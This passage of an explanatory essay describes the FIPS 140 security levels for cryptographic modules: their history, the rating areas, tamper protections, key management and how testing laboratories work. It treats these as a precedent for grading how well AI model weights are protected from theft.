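# FIPS 140 security levels as a precedent for grading the security of AI model weights

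## The standard, the program and the four levels

FIPS 140 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140) is a US government standard for devices and software that encrypt data and hold the keys to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes the standard and runs a program with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that checks products against it. A product that passes receives a public certificate with a rating from Level 1 (lowest) to Level 4 (highest). US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use products that have passed or products approved for classified work. The current edition, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019).

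### Keys, weights and modules

A cryptographic key is the value that controls how encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext). It is usually a random-looking number short enough to print on a page. The encryption algorithm is normally public, so the data stays secret only if the key does. Keys are also used to make digital signatures, which show who sent a message. A thief who copies a key can therefore read whatever it protects or sign in the owner's name, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there.

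Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, have the same weakness. They are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's usage rules or monitoring. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. Engineers have spent decades building hardware that uses keys without releasing them, and AI developers would like to do roughly the same with weights. FIPS 140 also provides a public scale and an outside laboratory, which a developer's account of its own security cannot. In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, proposed a scale for weights with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The comparison with keys is limited by size, since a key fits easily inside one chip and the weights of a large model fill the memory of many.

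A cryptographic module is where a key has to exist in usable form while a computer works with it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) is the newest edition of the international standard for these modules. It defines a module as the hardware, together with software or firmware (software built into a device), that performs security functions inside a cryptographic boundary. A module can be a smart card, a chip in a phone, a software library, or a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them in plaintext.

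The cryptographic boundary is the perimeter that the vendor declares around the module. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994) defined it as a contiguous physical perimeter. ISO/IEC now defines it as a line around a set of components, which fits software better. The laboratory tests only what lies inside. If a vendor draws the boundary around an encryption card, the laboratory does not test the server that houses the card, the application that sends it requests or the administrator's laptop. NIST acknowledged in 1994 that a conforming module does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

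The module must protect the sensitive security parameters (SSPs) inside its boundary, which are the keys, passwords and other values whose disclosure or alteration would compromise the module. Some SSPs, such as private keys and PINs, must stay secret, while others, such as public keys, can be known to everyone but must be protected from tampering. If an attacker replaces a correspondent's public key with their own, the module will encrypt messages that the attacker can read and the correspondent can't.

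### Why governments wanted grades

The levels came from a working group of users and vendors, which had to cover a wide range of data and locations. NIST's examples of data ran from low-value administrative records through million-dollar funds transfers to data that protect lives. Modules had to work in guarded facilities, offices and completely unprotected locations. A single strict requirement would have made them too expensive for low-value data. NIST saw that agencies were already often deciding not to encrypt because they considered encryption hardware too expensive. Level 1 therefore let ordinary software on an ordinary personal computer qualify, on the view that weak protection for a key was better than leaving a file unencrypted.

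The four levels grade the security of the module that holds the key, not the strength of the cipher. According to ISO/IEC, the cryptographic techniques are identical over the four levels. A Level 1 library and a Level 4 device may run the same algorithm with the same key length, which makes their ciphertext equally hard to break, but the key is harder to extract from the Level 4 device.

### Who does what

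The vendor designs the module, defines its boundary, writes the documentation and hires a laboratory. The laboratory must be independent and accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which sets requirements for its staff, equipment and quality control. The laboratory follows a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, which specifies the evidence the vendor must provide and the test procedure for each security requirement. According to NIST's web page on the program, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the purpose is to keep testing objective and consistent across laboratories.

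The laboratory then sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the two governments run jointly. The Canadian partner is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. CMVP reviewers check the laboratory's report rather than testing the module themselves, and they resolve their comments with the laboratory. If they are satisfied, they issue a validation and enter it in a public database. The validation confirms that a named version of the module met the tests. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the program's job as validating "third-party assertions" that a module meets the standard.

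Buyers' requirements keep the program going. According to NIST's overview page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies must treat unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, as if the data were plaintext. A vendor therefore cannot sell them an unvalidated product for protecting data, even if it is better than the validated ones. The April 2026 version of the page reports that more than 5,000 modules have been validated since the program began, and that over 1,000 of them are active. By December 2026, Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, was using 854 public records under the current edition, FIPS 140-3.

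### From a manufacturer's word to an international standard

The original 1982 standard, FIPS 140, covered equipment that used one cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. An agency could rely on an endorsement from the National Security Agency or, in some cases, on the manufacturer's written assurance. FIPS 140-1 replaced FIPS 140 in January 1994 and introduced the four levels.

No program yet existed to test products against the levels, so NIST phased one in. At first, agencies could buy equipment if the manufacturer affirmed in writing that it complied. The CMVP started in 1995. Starting six months later, a module had to be at least in the queue for validation, and a year after that it had to be validated. Agencies could keep using equipment they had bought under the easier rules for the rest of its life.

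NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), or FIPS 140-2, updated the requirements after comments from vendors, laboratories and users. NIST committed to reviewing the standard every five years, but its successor, FIPS 140-3, took almost eighteen years to appear. NIST posted drafts in July 2007 and December 2009, asked for more comments on the second in 2012, and adopted neither. NIST says in FIPS 140-3 that no consensus formed until a new edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, appeared in 2012.

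That standard had grown out of earlier versions of FIPS 140. In August 2015 NIST asked the public about using it as the federal standard, and in March 2019 the Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3, which does so. The reason given in the Federal Register (2019) notice is that companies now build, market and use this kind of cryptography all over the world. Testing under FIPS 140-3 began in September 2020. Ivezic (2026) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on September 21, 2026.

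FIPS 140-3 itself is short because the requirements are in ISO/IEC 19790 and the tests are in ISO/IEC 24759. NIST cannot rewrite either of those standards, but it controls the annexes, where it can substitute its own rules through the SP 800-140 series. One publication in that series is its list of approved algorithms.

It is not entirely clear which edition of the ISO standard applies. FIPS 140-3 cites by date the second edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), which was corrected in 2015. But FIPS 140-3 also has a clause under which the latest edition of the cited document applies, and a third edition replaced the second in February 2025. Read literally, the clause points to the 2025 text. In practice, NIST still named the 2012 edition with its 2015 corrections when it last updated its page of governing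 documents in November 2025. The new edition also has concepts that the CMVP will need to interpret before laboratories can test them, according to *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), a report on a conference of the field by atsec, a company that runs testing laboratories. The safest reading is that the corrected 2012 edition remains the working text until the CMVP announces a change.

### The four levels

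A module at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it. The table condenses NIST's overviews of the levels from 1994 and from the *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009). The ISO wording differs in detail, but the levels follow the same progression.

| Level | What the module needs | What the level is for |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | An approved algorithm and production-grade parts; no special physical protection | Settings where guards, network controls and office procedures protect the module from outside |
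| Level 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks; a check that the operator holds an authorized role | Physical security at low cost |
| Level 3 | Strong construction, often with circuitry that erases keys when someone opens a cover; a check of the operator's individual identity; a protected path for keys going in and out | Keeping an intruder away from the keys |
| Level 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction; defenses against abnormal voltage and temperature | Locations with no physical protection |

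A Level 2 module needs to verify only the operator's role, such as administrator, so ten administrators may share one password. Level 3 requires the module to verify the operator's identity, which means establishing which administrator is using it.

Some of the requirements added at higher levels apply to the vendor's development process rather than the finished device. According to NIST's 2009 overview, a vendor aiming for Level 3 also needs automated configuration management (a system that tracks every version of every component), a detailed design and low-level testing. A table of the requirements in atsec (2019) shows similar steps, with low-level testing replacing functional testing as the level rises. Two devices with the same casing and code could therefore receive different ratings because one vendor kept better records.

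### Eleven ratings and one number

A laboratory examines a module and rates it separately in eleven areas. The single number on the certificate summarizes those ratings. The table lists the areas in the current standard, with ratings for an imaginary HSM.

| Area | What the laboratory examines | Imaginary HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Module specification | The boundary, the components and the algorithms | 3 |
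| Interfaces | Every route by which data and commands enter or leave | 3 |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may do what, and how the module checks | 4 |
| Software/firmware security | Whether the module can detect changes to its own code | 3 |
| Operational environment | The operating system beneath the module's code | Not applicable |
| Physical security | Seals, enclosures and tamper circuits | 4 |
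| Non-invasive security | Leaks an attacker can measure from outside, such as variations in power use | 3 |
| SSP management | How keys and passwords arise, move, rest and disappear | 3 |
| Self-tests | Checks the module runs on itself | 3 |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, vendor testing, delivery and manuals | 3 |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defenses against attacks outside the other ten areas | Not applicable |

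The standard has had eleven areas since 1994, but some of them have changed. In 2001 the list still included electromagnetic interference and the finite state model, a formal description of the states a module can be in. The current list has software/firmware security and non-invasive security instead, and the finite state model is now one item under life-cycle assurance.

NIST set the rule for combining the ratings in 1994. In each area with levels, the module gets the highest level at which it meets every requirement. The overall rating is the lowest of these levels, and the module must also meet all the requirements in any area without levels. For the imaginary HSM, the ratings that count are 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so the overall rating is Level 3. If the vendor had met only the Level 2 requirements on non-invasive security, the overall rating would drop to Level 2, even though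 the casing would still meet Level 4.

The overall level is the lowest of the area ratings because an attacker needs only one weakness. Someone who can read a key from fluctuations in power use has no reason to drill through the enclosure. If the overall level were an average, a vendor could offset that leak with a stronger enclosure. But the minimum leaves out information that some buyers need. An agency that wants to put a device in an unguarded hallway cares more about physical security than about the quality of the manuals, and it can find the right device only by reading the area ratings. Vendors seem to know this. In sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a list of modules under test, Apple's entry for the hardware that stores keys in its own chips carries a label that apparently means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

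The minimum excludes areas that do not apply, which matters most for software. In the certificate database of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the entry for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, shows an overall rating of Level 1, with physical and non-invasive security marked as not applicable because the library has no casing to test.

### Why software stops at Level 2

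A software-only module cannot be rated higher than Level 2 overall. NIST's 2009 draft explains that Level 3 is unavailable to software in some areas, and a module's overall rating is the lowest it receives in any area.

An area might stop there because of how the mechanisms work. Software runs on a machine that its vendor neither built nor controls. Whoever runs the operating system can in principle read the keys from memory, and no code inside the library can reliably prevent it. The defenses that distinguish Level 3, such as a strong enclosure or a circuit that erases keys when the cover opens, are properties of a physical object. The surroundings of a Level 1 module have to protect the secret parameters it uses, because, as NIST wrote in the same draft, Level 1 modules in general provide no protection for them.

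In 1994, NIST allowed cryptographic software on shared computers at Level 3 and even Level 4, provided the operating system had a high enough rating under a separate government scheme for trusted systems. This shifted the hard part of the evaluation to the operating system. The 2009 draft lists the cap on software's security level among its differences from FIPS 140-2, and the cap remains in FIPS 140-3.

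### The fifth level that NIST withdrew

The July 2007 draft of FIPS 140-3 proposed five security levels, but the December 2009 draft went back to four. NIST recorded the reversal in a cover note but did not explain it there. According to the note, the revision drew on public comments on the 2007 draft and a March 2008 workshop on software security, so the reason probably came up in the comments or at the workshop.

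One weak hint is that NIST's 2009 draft also removed Level 4's requirement for a formal model, a mathematical description of the module's design. Both changes made the top of the scale less demanding, and NIST had already remarked in 1994 that most products on the market fell short of Level 4. Vendors may have seen little use for a further level, but that is a guess.

### Mechanisms, and the buyer's choice

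The definitions of the four levels do not specify which attackers a module can keep out. A Level 2 module has seals or locks, and a Level 3 module has stronger construction and stricter checks on its operators. No level sets an attacker's budget, a number of hours or a required success rate. NIST came closest in the 2009 draft, where it wrote that Level 3 mechanisms should have "a high probability" of detecting and responding to physical attacks, but it gave no figure.

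NIST names example adversaries for the standard as a whole, not for each level. In 1994 and 2001 the examples were hackers, organized crime and economic competitors; in 2019, political activists replaced organized crime. Neither list includes foreign intelligence services, which fits a standard for unclassified information. In every edition, the stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. RAND, by contrast, defined SL1 to SL5 by the attackers that each level should withstand.

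Defining levels by mechanism makes them easier to test. A laboratory can open a device's cover and check whether the device erases its keys, and a second laboratory can repeat the test and get the same result. A laboratory could hardly certify that a device resists organized crime. The drawback of defining levels this way is that buyers have to work out for themselves how well a given set of mechanisms would protect against the attackers they expect.

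Agencies must use validated modules, but NIST's standard does not prescribe a level for any kind of data. The level "must be chosen" to suit the application and its environment, and the agency's responsible authority must ensure that the whole system is secure enough. ISO/IEC adds that a buyer may choose by the overall rating or by the rating in a particular area. Adoption is optional for private companies. Under these rules, a Level 1 library on a server in a guarded building and a Level 4 device in an unattended roadside cabinet are both compliant, and the agency must judge which level each location needs.

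## Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

The four levels differ most visibly in physical security, where FIPS 140 combines three kinds of defense. Tamper evidence is a visible sign on a seal, coating or enclosure that shows afterward that someone tried to get in. Tamper resistance is construction that makes getting in slow or likely to destroy the module. Tamper response is an automatic action by the module, normally erasing its keys, when it detects an intrusion. In the 2001 edition, NIST did not accept response circuits as a substitute for tamper evidence.

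Suppose a bank branch keeps an encryption box that holds the key protecting the branch's messages to head office. The box has a seal across the lid, a strong metal case and a switch that erases the key when someone lifts the lid. The table shows how these defenses would fare against three attacks.

| Attack | Tamper evidence (the seal) | Tamper resistance (the case) | Tamper response (the lid switch) |
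|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the box overnight and reseals it | Helps if an employee later notices that the seal is damaged or different | Delays the intruder, who has all night | Erases the key when the lid opens |
| An intruder drills through the side | The seal stays intact, though an employee may notice the hole | Delays the intruder and may lead them to wreck the electronics | Does nothing, because the lid stays shut |
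| A thief takes the box while it is switched off | No help: the bank knows the box is gone but not whether the thief has read the key | Delays the thief, who now has unlimited time | Works only if a battery powers the switch and the erasing circuit |

Tamper evidence lets the bank discover the intrusion and replace the key, although it doesn't keep the original key secret. Issuing a new key takes minutes and makes the stolen copy useless for new messages, but the thief may still be able to read old messages they recorded. Tamper evidence therefore suits secrets that the owner can replace. It is less suited to AI model weights, because a developer can't make stolen weights useless by training new ones.

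Tamper resistance can protect the key without anyone watching, but only if breaking in destroys the key. Under NIST's 2001 wording, forcing open a strong enclosure at Level 3 should probably damage the module so badly that it "will not function". That is weaker than erasing the key, because a memory chip can survive when the device around it is broken.

### What each defense depends on

Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the module, knows what an intact seal looks like and reports a damaged one. If a bank's staff check the module once a month, an intruder may be able to use a stolen key for a month before anyone thinks of replacing it. Numbered seals make it harder to hide a break by fitting a new seal of the same model, but only if someone compares the number with a record kept elsewhere.

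Even a careful inspector may miss tampering, so it is unwise to treat a seal that looks intact as proof that nobody has opened the box. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997), Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported on 94 kinds of seal from commercial and government suppliers. They learned to defeat all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and found that price was a poor guide to security. They were specialists and studied seals in general rather than labels on cryptographic modules, so their result does not give a failure rate for Level 2 products.

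Tamper resistance usually depends on someone arriving in time. A case that takes an hour to break open is good protection if an alarm brings a guard within ten minutes, but much less so in an unvisited roadside cabinet or a thief's workshop. FIPS 140 sets no minimum time for breaking in, so a buyer can't tell from the level whether guards would arrive soon enough.

Tamper response depends on power and a working sensor. NIST's 2001 text requires the erasing circuit to stay operational while the module contains plaintext keys. According to NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002), the circuit must work even when the module is switched off, for example by running on a battery. The sensor must also cover the intruder's route, and the erasure must finish before the intruder reaches the memory.

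A module that erases its keys when it detects tampering can also erase them by mistake. A faulty sensor or dying battery could destroy a bank's keys, so the bank needs a protected backup. Seals and strong cases don't carry this risk, which may be one reason to choose a lower security level for a module in a well-guarded room.

Tamper response also lets an owner check a device remotely, without sending anyone to inspect a seal, a benefit IBM used in its cryptographic cards of the late 1990s. If opening a card erases its signing key, a new signature from that key is evidence that the card is still intact, provided that the sensors would have detected an intrusion and software on the card has not leaked the key.

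### What the levels require

The physical requirements depend on the shape of the module, because a box may have a lid and air vents, while a chip has neither. A single-chip module may be a smart card. A multiple-chip embedded module is typically a circuit board inside a larger product, such as an expansion card in a server. A multiple-chip standalone module is a complete box, such as an encrypting router. The table condenses the 2001 requirements, most of which carry over to FIPS 140-3.

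| Level | Every shape | Single chip | Circuit board | Standalone box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Nothing more | An ordinary enclosure, if it has one | An ordinary metal or hard plastic enclosure |
| Level 2 | Visible signs of tampering | An opaque coating or enclosure that shows tampering | The same, or an opaque enclosure with seals or pick-resistant locks | An opaque enclosure, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any covers and doors |
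| Level 3 | Key erasure when someone opens a cover or door; vents that block probes | A hard opaque coating, or an enclosure whose removal would probably wreck the chip | Hard opaque resin around the circuits, or the requirements for a standalone box | Hard opaque resin, or a strong enclosure that an intruder could hardly force without wrecking the module |
| Level 4 | Defenses against abnormal temperature and voltage | A hard coating that an intruder could hardly peel, pry off or dissolve without wrecking the chip | An envelope that detects intrusion and triggers key erasure | The same |

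The coating at Level 1 protects the circuits only from damp and dirt. At Level 2 the cover must be opaque so that an intruder can't study the parts inside without leaving a mark. FIPS 140-3 relaxed this rule to allow translucent material as well, according to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chip manufacturer's guide to the standard.

Level 3 requires key erasure only for modules with a cover, a door or maintenance access. A circuit board cast in solid resin has none of these, so it can reach Level 3 without any tamper response. A stolen Level 3 module may therefore erase its keys when the thief opens it, or it may rely entirely on resin that the thief can work on for months.

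The detection envelope at Level 4 removes this difference for boards and boxes. NIST's example is a flexible plastic sheet wrapped around the module and printed with a winding electrical conductor. Cutting the sheet breaks or alters the circuit, and the module erases its keys. The envelope must detect any cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving that goes far enough to reach the keys. In the bank's case, it would detect the intruder who drills through the side. But NIST's 2001 text does not require an envelope for a single chip, which can reach Level 4 in physical security with a coating that is sufficiently hard to remove.

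FIPS 140-3 raised the requirements for Level 3 more than for the other levels, adding individually numbered or otherwise identifiable seals and the temperature and voltage requirements described below. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) counts the physical security statements a module must satisfy. Under FIPS 140-2 there were 18 at Level 1, 28 at Level 2, 41 at Level 3 and 68 at Level 4. Under FIPS 140-3 there are 18, 32, 62 and 76. The largest step used to be from Level 3 to Level 4 and is now from Level 2 to Level 3. These counts measure the amount of work rather than the difficulty of an attack, but they suggest that an old Level 3 rating is not equivalent to a new one.

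A chip manufacturer can't always meet the physical requirements alone. AMD offers a component for its Zynq chips that monitors a debugging port for tampering and erases stored keys. For a product to reach Level 3, the company that builds the chip into it must still integrate that component and supply the coatings and enclosure.

### Temperature, voltage and induced faults

Electronic circuits work reliably only within a certain range of temperature and voltage. Outside that range they can make errors, and an error at the wrong moment may lead a module to skip a check or release secret data. Such conditions could result from a deliberate attack or from an accident, such as a broken air conditioner.

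FIPS 140 has two ways of dealing with abnormal temperatures and voltages. Under environmental failure protection, the module continuously measures its temperature and voltage throughout its life, and shuts down or erases its keys when either leaves the normal range. Under environmental failure testing, the laboratory exposes the module to abnormal conditions and checks that its security holds. This testing shows only how the design behaved in the laboratory.

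In 2001 a vendor needed environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing only at Level 4. FIPS 140-3 requires one of the two at Level 3 and requires protection at Level 4. For the temperature test, NIST used to specify a range of −100 to +200 °C for every module. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), which contains the CMVP's changes to the international tests, instead starts the test at a normal operating temperature. The laboratory then cools the module until it shuts down or erases its keys, and does the same with heat. At Level 3 the vendor may choose separately for each condition, for example protection for voltage and testing for temperature. The CMVP added guidance on environmental testing in November 2026, listed in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, so some details may since have changed.

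Vendors also have to choose whether a module shuts down or erases its keys. A module that shuts down can keep its keys, which is convenient if it got cold by accident, such as overnight in a delivery van, but riskier if a thief chilled it deliberately. Erasing the keys protects them better from a thief but causes the owner more trouble. Schaffer specifies that the public security policy must state which of the two the module does, so a buyer can check before installing it.

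Level 4 also requires protection against fault induction, in which an attacker causes a computing error to learn a secret. A brief, well-aimed disturbance can corrupt one calculation while barely changing the module's average temperature or voltage, so slow environmental sensors may miss it. A designer can add other defenses, such as performing a calculation twice and releasing the result only if the answers agree. The fault induction requirement is new in FIPS 140-3, so a Level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2 does not imply this protection.

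### How a laboratory attacks a module

Much of the equipment for physical testing could be found in a home workshop. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* suggests knives, small screwdrivers, chisels, a hammer, a saw, a rotary tool, a heat gun and dentist's picks. It also lists a magnifying glass, a strong light, an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. The testing laboratory decides which tools it needs and must have a separate accredited laboratory calibrate its measuring instruments.

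A tester checks a seal by trying to remove it and put it back without leaving a visible sign. NIST's 2002 guidance applies the same idea to smart cards, which fail if a tester can take out the chip and replace it with no visible trace on the card or the chip's exposed surface. The guidance says that the user should "easily observe signs of tampering", which is a sensible goal but leaves room for judgment, because a clerk may miss signs that are obvious to a tester with a magnifying glass. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, excludes physical tests and gives the removal of a sticker as its example.

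The 2002 guidance also limits what the tester may do to a removable cover at Level 3. The tester may open it, pry it or take it apart with basic tools, but may not drill, burn or dissolve the enclosure itself. Visible rivets are an exception because they show how to remove the cover. The module fails if the tester can disable the tamper response before it erases the keys. NIST reasoned that an intruder who can get a probe that far could very likely also read the keys.

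Protection against cutting through the enclosure is a Level 4 requirement. NIST made a similar distinction for hard coatings under FIPS 140-2, excluding drilling, milling and grinding from the Level 3 tests. If the current tests keep this limit, a Level 3 rating gives little assurance that a case, however strong, will resist an intruder who drills through its side.

The standard requires "hard" and "strong" materials without specifying how hard or strong. Under Schaffer's test requirements, the vendor describes the strength of the material and explains why it suits the design. The tester then checks the hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor expects during use, storage or shipping. This prevents a vendor from relying on a resin that softens in a hot warehouse, but it also gives the vendor some influence over what counts as hard enough. The laboratory has to describe its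 method, tools and results to the CMVP rather than just answer yes or no.

NIST's guidance told laboratories testing a Level 4 envelope to assume a "highly motivated" attacker without the technical resources of a major university or a government agency. The envelope failed if the laboratory could use readily available technology to reach the keys undetected. In 1998 NIST counted an X-ray machine as readily available, but not an electron tunneling microscope.

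This is an exception to the rule that FIPS 140 describes mechanisms rather than attackers. It comes from guidance for a superseded edition, but it shows what NIST intended the test for its highest level to do. The test did not cover attacks by a foreign intelligence service with a good laboratory. NIST also judged availability at the time of validation, so an envelope that passed one year might fail a few years later, once better tools had become common.

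### Attacks that leave the module closed

Some attacks, which FIPS 140-3 calls non-invasive, do not require opening the module. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. In power analysis, an attacker measures these variations over many operations and uses statistics to work out the key. Other non-invasive attacks use the time an operation takes or the electromagnetic radiation from the chip. These attacks leave the seal and case intact and don't trigger the sensors in a detection envelope, so none of the three physical defenses is designed to stop them.

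A vendor can reduce the leak by changing how the module calculates, for instance by mixing random values into the data so that power use no longer depends on the key. On paper, FIPS 140-3 requires the vendor to document any such techniques at Levels 1 and 2, and the laboratory to test them at Levels 3 and 4. By atsec's count, Level 3 has four tests for non-invasive security and 68 for physical security.

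To run those tests, a laboratory needs an approved metric, which specifies what to measure and how much leakage is too much. The metrics belong in one of the annexes that NIST controls, which NIST replaced in March 2020 with *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). Despite the title, the CMVP does not appear to have approved any metrics. Security policies for FIPS 140-3 modules often state that, until NIST defines these requirements, defenses against non-invasive attacks fall under "mitigation of other attacks". NIST's announcements from August 2023 to November 2026 include no guidance on non-invasive security that would change this.

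In practice, the CMVP does not seem to require laboratories to measure these leaks against a common pass mark. The imaginary HSM in the earlier table has a Level 3 rating for non-invasive security, but a real one would probably show "not applicable". A vendor may have strong defenses against power analysis, and may have paid for tests under another scheme, but the buyer can't infer either from the FIPS 140 level.

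The standard *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (ISO/IEC, 2024) provides metrics for Levels 3 and 4 and may offer a suitable method. The laboratory measures at the module's boundary, using the inputs and outputs available there. ISO/IEC describes the approach as "push-button", with repeatable tests at moderate cost, which suits a validation program. However, a fixed procedure may miss a leak that a skilled attacker would find by adapting the measurements to the device.

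### A Level 4 HSM

In November 1998, IBM's 4758 cryptographic card received the first Level 4 validation. IBM also sold a Level 3 version of the same basic device with weaker tamper detection. This is a rare case in which tamper detection accounts for most of the difference between two levels.

A more recent example is the IBM 4770-001, an HSM on a card that plugs into a server. In its public security policy, IBM (2023) classifies the card as a multiple-chip embedded module and claims Level 4 in every applicable area of FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4558* confirms the overall Level 4 rating and describes a "tamper responding hardware boundary" around the firmware. The server lies outside that boundary, so an intruder can open the server's case without tampering with the module.

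If the intruder cuts or drills into the protected part of a Level 4 card, the detection envelope should register the damage and the card should erase its plaintext keys. If a thief pulls the card out of a server that is switched off, the detection circuit must still be working, because the rule applies whenever plaintext keys are present. If the thief heats the card or changes its supply voltage, the card must shut down, erase its keys or have passed tests showing that its security holds. The three attacks on the bank's card should therefore fail to get the key, provided that the intruder has no better equipment than the laboratory had.

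The one exception on the certificate is "mitigation of other attacks," which is marked as not applicable. Vendors could claim defenses against power analysis there, because FIPS 140-2 had no separate area for non-invasive security. IBM may have built such defenses into the card without submitting them for validation, but the Level 4 rating is not evidence of them. The certificate reached its sunset date in September 2026, along with the other FIPS 140-2 validations. This did not weaken the card's physical defenses, but an agency that needs a currently validated module now has to find a different certificate.

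## How the levels govern keys

A strong case and its sensors protect a key while it sits inside a module. FIPS 140-3 also governs how the module creates the key, how the key reaches other modules, who can use it and how the module destroys it. In the bank branch example from the previous section, head office keeps the key for the branch's messages in an HSM, and the branch needs a copy in its encryption box.

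The levels change these rules much less than they change the rules for physical security. By atsec's count, a module must satisfy 24 statements on SSP management at Level 1 and 34 at Level 4. Under FIPS 140-2, key management had 35 statements at both Level 1 and Level 2, and 42 at both Level 3 and Level 4. Under FIPS 140-3, each level adds requirements, so summaries written for FIPS 140-2 are often wrong about the new edition.

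| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the operator | No check required | By role | By identity | By identity, with several factors |
| Secret keys that people carry in or out | Plaintext allowed | Plaintext allowed | Encrypted, or in components over a trusted channel | The same, with several factors for each component |
| Zeroization | The operator may do it by following a procedure | The module does it and signals completion | Same as Level 2 | The module erases encrypted SSPs too and returns to its factory state |

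### Who may operate the module

Every module must have a crypto officer role, for the person or program that sets it up and manages its keys. A Level 1 module has to keep the officer's services separate from other services, but it does not have to check who is using them. A program that calls a Level 1 library can act as the officer by calling one of the officer's functions. The library relies on the computer's login to keep out unauthorized users.

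At Level 2 the module must check at least the operator's role and must itself enforce the rules for that check. If passwords must have a minimum length, for example, the module must reject short ones, because an instruction in the manual is no longer enough. The operator also has to replace any factory-set password after first using it. Under Schaffer's test requirements, if a procedure controls first access, the tester must also try to access the module before it is initialized and confirm that it refuses.

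Level 3 requires checking each person's identity, so the bank can withdraw one officer's access without changing everyone's password. Level 4 adds a second factor, such as a smart card used with a password. FIPS 140-2 required only an identity check at both levels, and older summaries still describe Level 4 that way. They also tend to repeat FIPS 140-2's general rule that a random guess must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. FIPS 140-3 replaced that rule with separate requirements for each type of authentication, taken from NIST's digital identity guidelines.

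### Generating the key

Head office's HSM creates the key by drawing 256 random bits. A long key gives little protection if its bits are predictable. Most generators expand a short random seed into a long output, and an attacker who knows the method can guess the seed instead of the key. If the seed has only 40 unpredictable bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and a well-equipped attacker could try them all.

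atsec's 2019 table shows that the rules on random generation are the same at all four levels, so a free software library must meet the same ones as a Level 4 HSM. The module must keep the generator's internal state secret, because someone who reads it may be able to predict the next key. It must also keep secret any random data that comes from outside the cryptographic boundary.

These rules are still getting stricter. In April 2026 NIST recommended that vendors evaluate physical noise sources, such as unstable circuits on a chip, under several operating conditions, and this becomes a requirement after December 31, 2026. A source that looks random in a laboratory at room temperature may be more predictable when used somewhere cold.

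### Getting the key to the branch

The two devices can often establish a key over an ordinary network without anyone carrying it. In key agreement, they exchange public values and each calculates the same secret key, which never crosses the network. In key transport, the HSM encrypts an existing key so that only the branch's box can decrypt it. Both methods are available at every level, provided the CMVP has approved the algorithm used.

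A key sent between devices is no more secure than the method used to send it. Suppose the HSM sends the 256-bit key under 2048-bit RSA encryption, which NIST rates at about 112 bits of strength. An attacker who recorded the transfer would attack the RSA encryption rather than the key. NIST's guidance requires the sender to authenticate the whole encrypted message, including any other SSPs in it, so that nobody can alter it on the way. In April 2026 NIST added rules for hybrid methods, which combine two ways of establishing a key so that an attacker should have to break both. One use is to pair an established method with a newer one designed to withstand quantum computers.

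Automated methods work only if the branch's box already holds something that lets it recognize head office, so someone may have to bring the first key by hand. ISO/IEC distinguishes direct entry, in which a person types the key, from electronic entry, in which the key is loaded from a device such as a smart card and the person carrying it may never learn the key's value.

At Levels 1 and 2, a clerk may type the whole key in plaintext, which takes 64 hexadecimal characters. The module must check for typing errors and block its data output while the clerk types, so that the key can't leak through another connection. These rules don't stop the clerk from photographing the paper the key is written on. The sender must encrypt secret keys transferred wirelessly, even at Level 1.

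At Level 3, an encrypted key may still enter or leave the module by any route, but a secret or private key in plaintext may do so only in separate components and over a trusted channel. A trusted channel is a protected link between the module and the person or device at the other end, kept separate from the module's other traffic. A keypad wired to its own port could provide one. The 2025 ISO/IEC edition renames it the "plaintext trusted path", which is clearer because encrypted keys don't need it.

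The 2019 atsec table lists encryption, a trusted channel and split knowledge as three alternatives for Levels 3 and 4. That is correct for a password, which may be sent whole over a trusted channel, but too lenient for a plaintext secret key, which must be split and sent over a trusted channel. atsec's 2020 summary does list the trusted channel as a requirement for split knowledge.

### Split knowledge, with numbers

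Split knowledge means dividing a key among several people so that no single person learns anything useful about it. The usual method is exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

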